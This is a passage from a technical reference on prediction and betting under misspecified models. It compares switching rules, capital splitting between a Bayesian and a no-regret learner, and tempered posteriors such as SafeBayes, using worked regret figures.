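The threshold can be far lower. This remedy and the next are deductions original to this reference, although both rest on familiar arguments. Suppose the truth is on the list with prior weight $\lambda$. The Bayesian then always has at least $\lambda$ times the wealth of a trader who bets the truth. For the no-regret learner to gain a factor of $T/\lambda$ on the Bayesian, it would have to gain a factor of at least $T$ on the trader who bets the truth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most $1/T$. So the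 trader can switch as soon as

$$D_t \ge \ln\frac{T}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

and still have at most a $1/T$ chance of leaving a correct list.

For a million rounds and three equally weighted models, this threshold is 14.9 units. In the running example, the trader typically crosses it around round 610. On any sequence, the trader's regret exceeds the no-regret learner's by at most the threshold plus $L$, where $L$ covers any overshoot in the last round before the switch. With the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule as the fallback, worst-case regret is therefore of order $\ln T$ instead of roughly $\sqrt T$.

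A false switch also does little harm, because the fallback's regret after a million rounds is only about 7 units. The trader could accept a one-in-14 chance of a false switch. This lowers the threshold to 3.7 and, if the list is right, adds at most about one unit to expected regret.

If the market never closes, a trader using either switching rule has to settle on some fixed probability of a false switch. After a false switch, the trader's regret keeps growing as a no-regret learner's does, and the trader loses all its wealth to any Bayesian that kept the correct list.

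### Splitting the capital

A simpler remedy is to put half of the starting capital in an account that the Bayesian manages and half in an account that the no-regret learner manages, and never move money between them. If the two learners would turn the whole capital into $W_B$ and $W_N$, the trader ends up with

$$\frac{W_B + W_N}{2} \ge \frac12 \max(W_B, W_N)$$

It therefore trails the better of the two by at most $\ln 2$, on every sequence of states and after any number of rounds. It doesn't need a threshold, a known closing date or a lower limit on bets. If the list contains the truth, the trader stays within a constant factor of one who knows the truth, and so survives with certainty against anyone who can't foresee the states. If the list is wrong, the trader survives whenever the no-regret learner would.

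The trader can also split the capital unequally. If a fraction $p$ goes to the no-regret learner and the rest to the Bayesian, the trader's log wealth trails the Bayesian's by at most $\ln(1/(1-p))$ and the no-regret learner's by at most $\ln(1/p)$. With $p = 0.01$, these bounds are about 0.01 and 4.6.

This makes the switching rules unnecessary. A trader that would switch after falling $c$ units behind the no-regret learner could instead put a fraction $e^{-c}$ of its capital in reserve. It would then never fall more than $c$ behind or leave a correct list by mistake. For the threshold of 14.9, the reserve is one three-millionth of the capital.

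The table compares regret after a million rounds in which state 1 has probability 0.7. The right list of candidate probabilities for state 1 is 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, and the wrong list has 0.8 in place of 0.7.

| Trader | List is right | List is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 1.6 | 28,000 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Robust update | At most 3.4 | 28,000 |
| Switch at a threshold of order $\sqrt t$ | 1.6 | 15,800 |
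| Switch at 14.9 units | 1.6 | 22 |
| Half the capital to each learner | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 1% of the capital in reserve | 1.6 | 11.7 |

The split relies on the standard bound for Bayesian mixtures, which *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* derives for arbitrary prediction strategies. The paper adds that such bounds apply unchanged to investment if each strategy's growth factor replaces the probability it gave to the outcome. The split trader is a Bayesian with a wider prior. If its fallback is the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, half of its prior weight is on the short list and half is spread over every distribution.

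Because the accounts hold real money, the trader never has to calculate how much to trust each learner. The split therefore also protects against random errors in how the Bayesian weighs its old beliefs, since those errors can ruin only the Bayesian's account. A trader that worries about the truth moving among the distributions on its list can run the robust update in that account. If the truth might move between distributions that aren't on the list, the fallback has to adapt as well. Easley and colleagues cite no-regret algorithms whose regret is logarithmic in $T$ and proportional to the number of changes.

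When payoffs add up instead of multiplying, this kind of protection adds more regret. Sani and colleagues' 2014 algorithm, $(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{B})$-Prod, loses at most a constant to one favoured strategy, but its regret can exceed that of a no-regret fallback by about $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) proves a similar bound and credits the result to Even-Dar and colleagues (2008) and Sani's group. In this method, the favoured strategy's weight never changes, while the weights of the others rise and fall with their advantage over it. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) uses the algorithm to design a bidder for repeated auctions. The bidder has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and never trails one that always bids zero by more than a constant.

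### Tempered posteriors

Statisticians who worry about wrong models often weaken the evidence instead, with the generalized Bayes rule mentioned earlier. Its result is a tempered posterior, with a power $\eta$ called the learning rate:

$$\lambda^k_t \propto \lambda^k_0 \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \left(\theta^k_{s_\tau}\right)^{\eta}$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 1$, the learner follows Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ it ignores the data. Unlike under-reaction, a fixed rate between 0 and 1 only delays the Bayesian's certainty.

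Grünwald and van Ommen developed SafeBayes to choose $\eta$ from the data. For each candidate $\eta$, it goes through the observations in order and computes each model's log loss on the next one. It then averages these losses, weighting each model by its current posterior probability, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would average the models' predictions first and then take the log loss. SafeBayes picks the $\eta$ for which these average losses have the smallest total.

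The difference matters in the regression experiments, where many bad curves together gave the data a high probability. The mixture scored well even though the individual curves scored badly. SafeBayes uses the individual scores, so it lowered the learning rate. In the simplest example, it chose a rate of about 0.4 after 100 data points, and its fitted curve no longer followed the noise. Across the experiments, SafeBayes had much lower squared error than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and was hardly worse when the model was right. It also gave a more reliable estimate of its own squared error. Bayesian methods for choosing the learning rate did not lower it nearly enough.

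SafeBayes would not slow down the Bayesian trader in the running example. It chooses a low learning rate only if the posterior fails to concentrate, but this trader loses money because its posterior does concentrate. The average loss of its individual models is smallest when all the weight is on 0.8. If the trader set $\eta$ to 0.2 anyway, it would bet 0.756 instead of 0.807 after 20 typical rounds, but practically 0.8 by round 500.

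This is an instance of a general result. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once a posterior concentrates, predictions at any two fixed learning rates become indistinguishable, whether or not the model is right. In its simulations with normal data, varying the rate from 0.01 to 100 had almost no effect on accuracy in moderately large samples. The result also holds if the rate shrinks as the sample grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. If the rate shrinks like $1/n$, the evidence stops accumulating and the learner can keep a mixture. But for that mixture to predict 0.7 in the running example, the rate would have to be about $1.25/n$, which the learner could work out only if it knew the truth.

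A posterior that scores the mixture directly does better. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the weights whose averaged prediction best fits all the data so far, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. These weights settle on a single model if that model is true, and otherwise on the best mixture. In the running example, many mixtures predict 0.7, and because of the penalty the learner uses the one closest to equal weights, which is about 35% on 0.8, 37% on 0.9 and 27% on 0.3. The learner has to refit the weights to the whole history, because it can't compute them from the old weights and the latest state alone. If every mixture is wrong, the learner still has linear regret.

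Tempering can repair overconfidence about parameters. In the earlier market, the last state recurs with probability 0.9 and each state occurs half the time in the long run. After 1,000 rounds, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor's posterior for the probability of state 1 has a standard deviation of 0.016. But the observed frequency varies three times as much between samples, because neighbouring rounds usually have the same state, so the bettor's 95% intervals contain the long-run frequency only about 49% of the time. A learning rate of 1/9 corrects this by making the posterior three times as wide. However, the bettor still bets about half its wealth on each state, and still loses 0.37 per round to a trader who has noticed the repetition.

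When a model has several parameters, each may need a different correction, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a single learning rate cannot in general provide them all. Finding a suitable rate is also hard. In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing it by comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in the standard linear model with normal errors, the p-value from this check cannot be used to distinguish one learning rate from another at any sample size.
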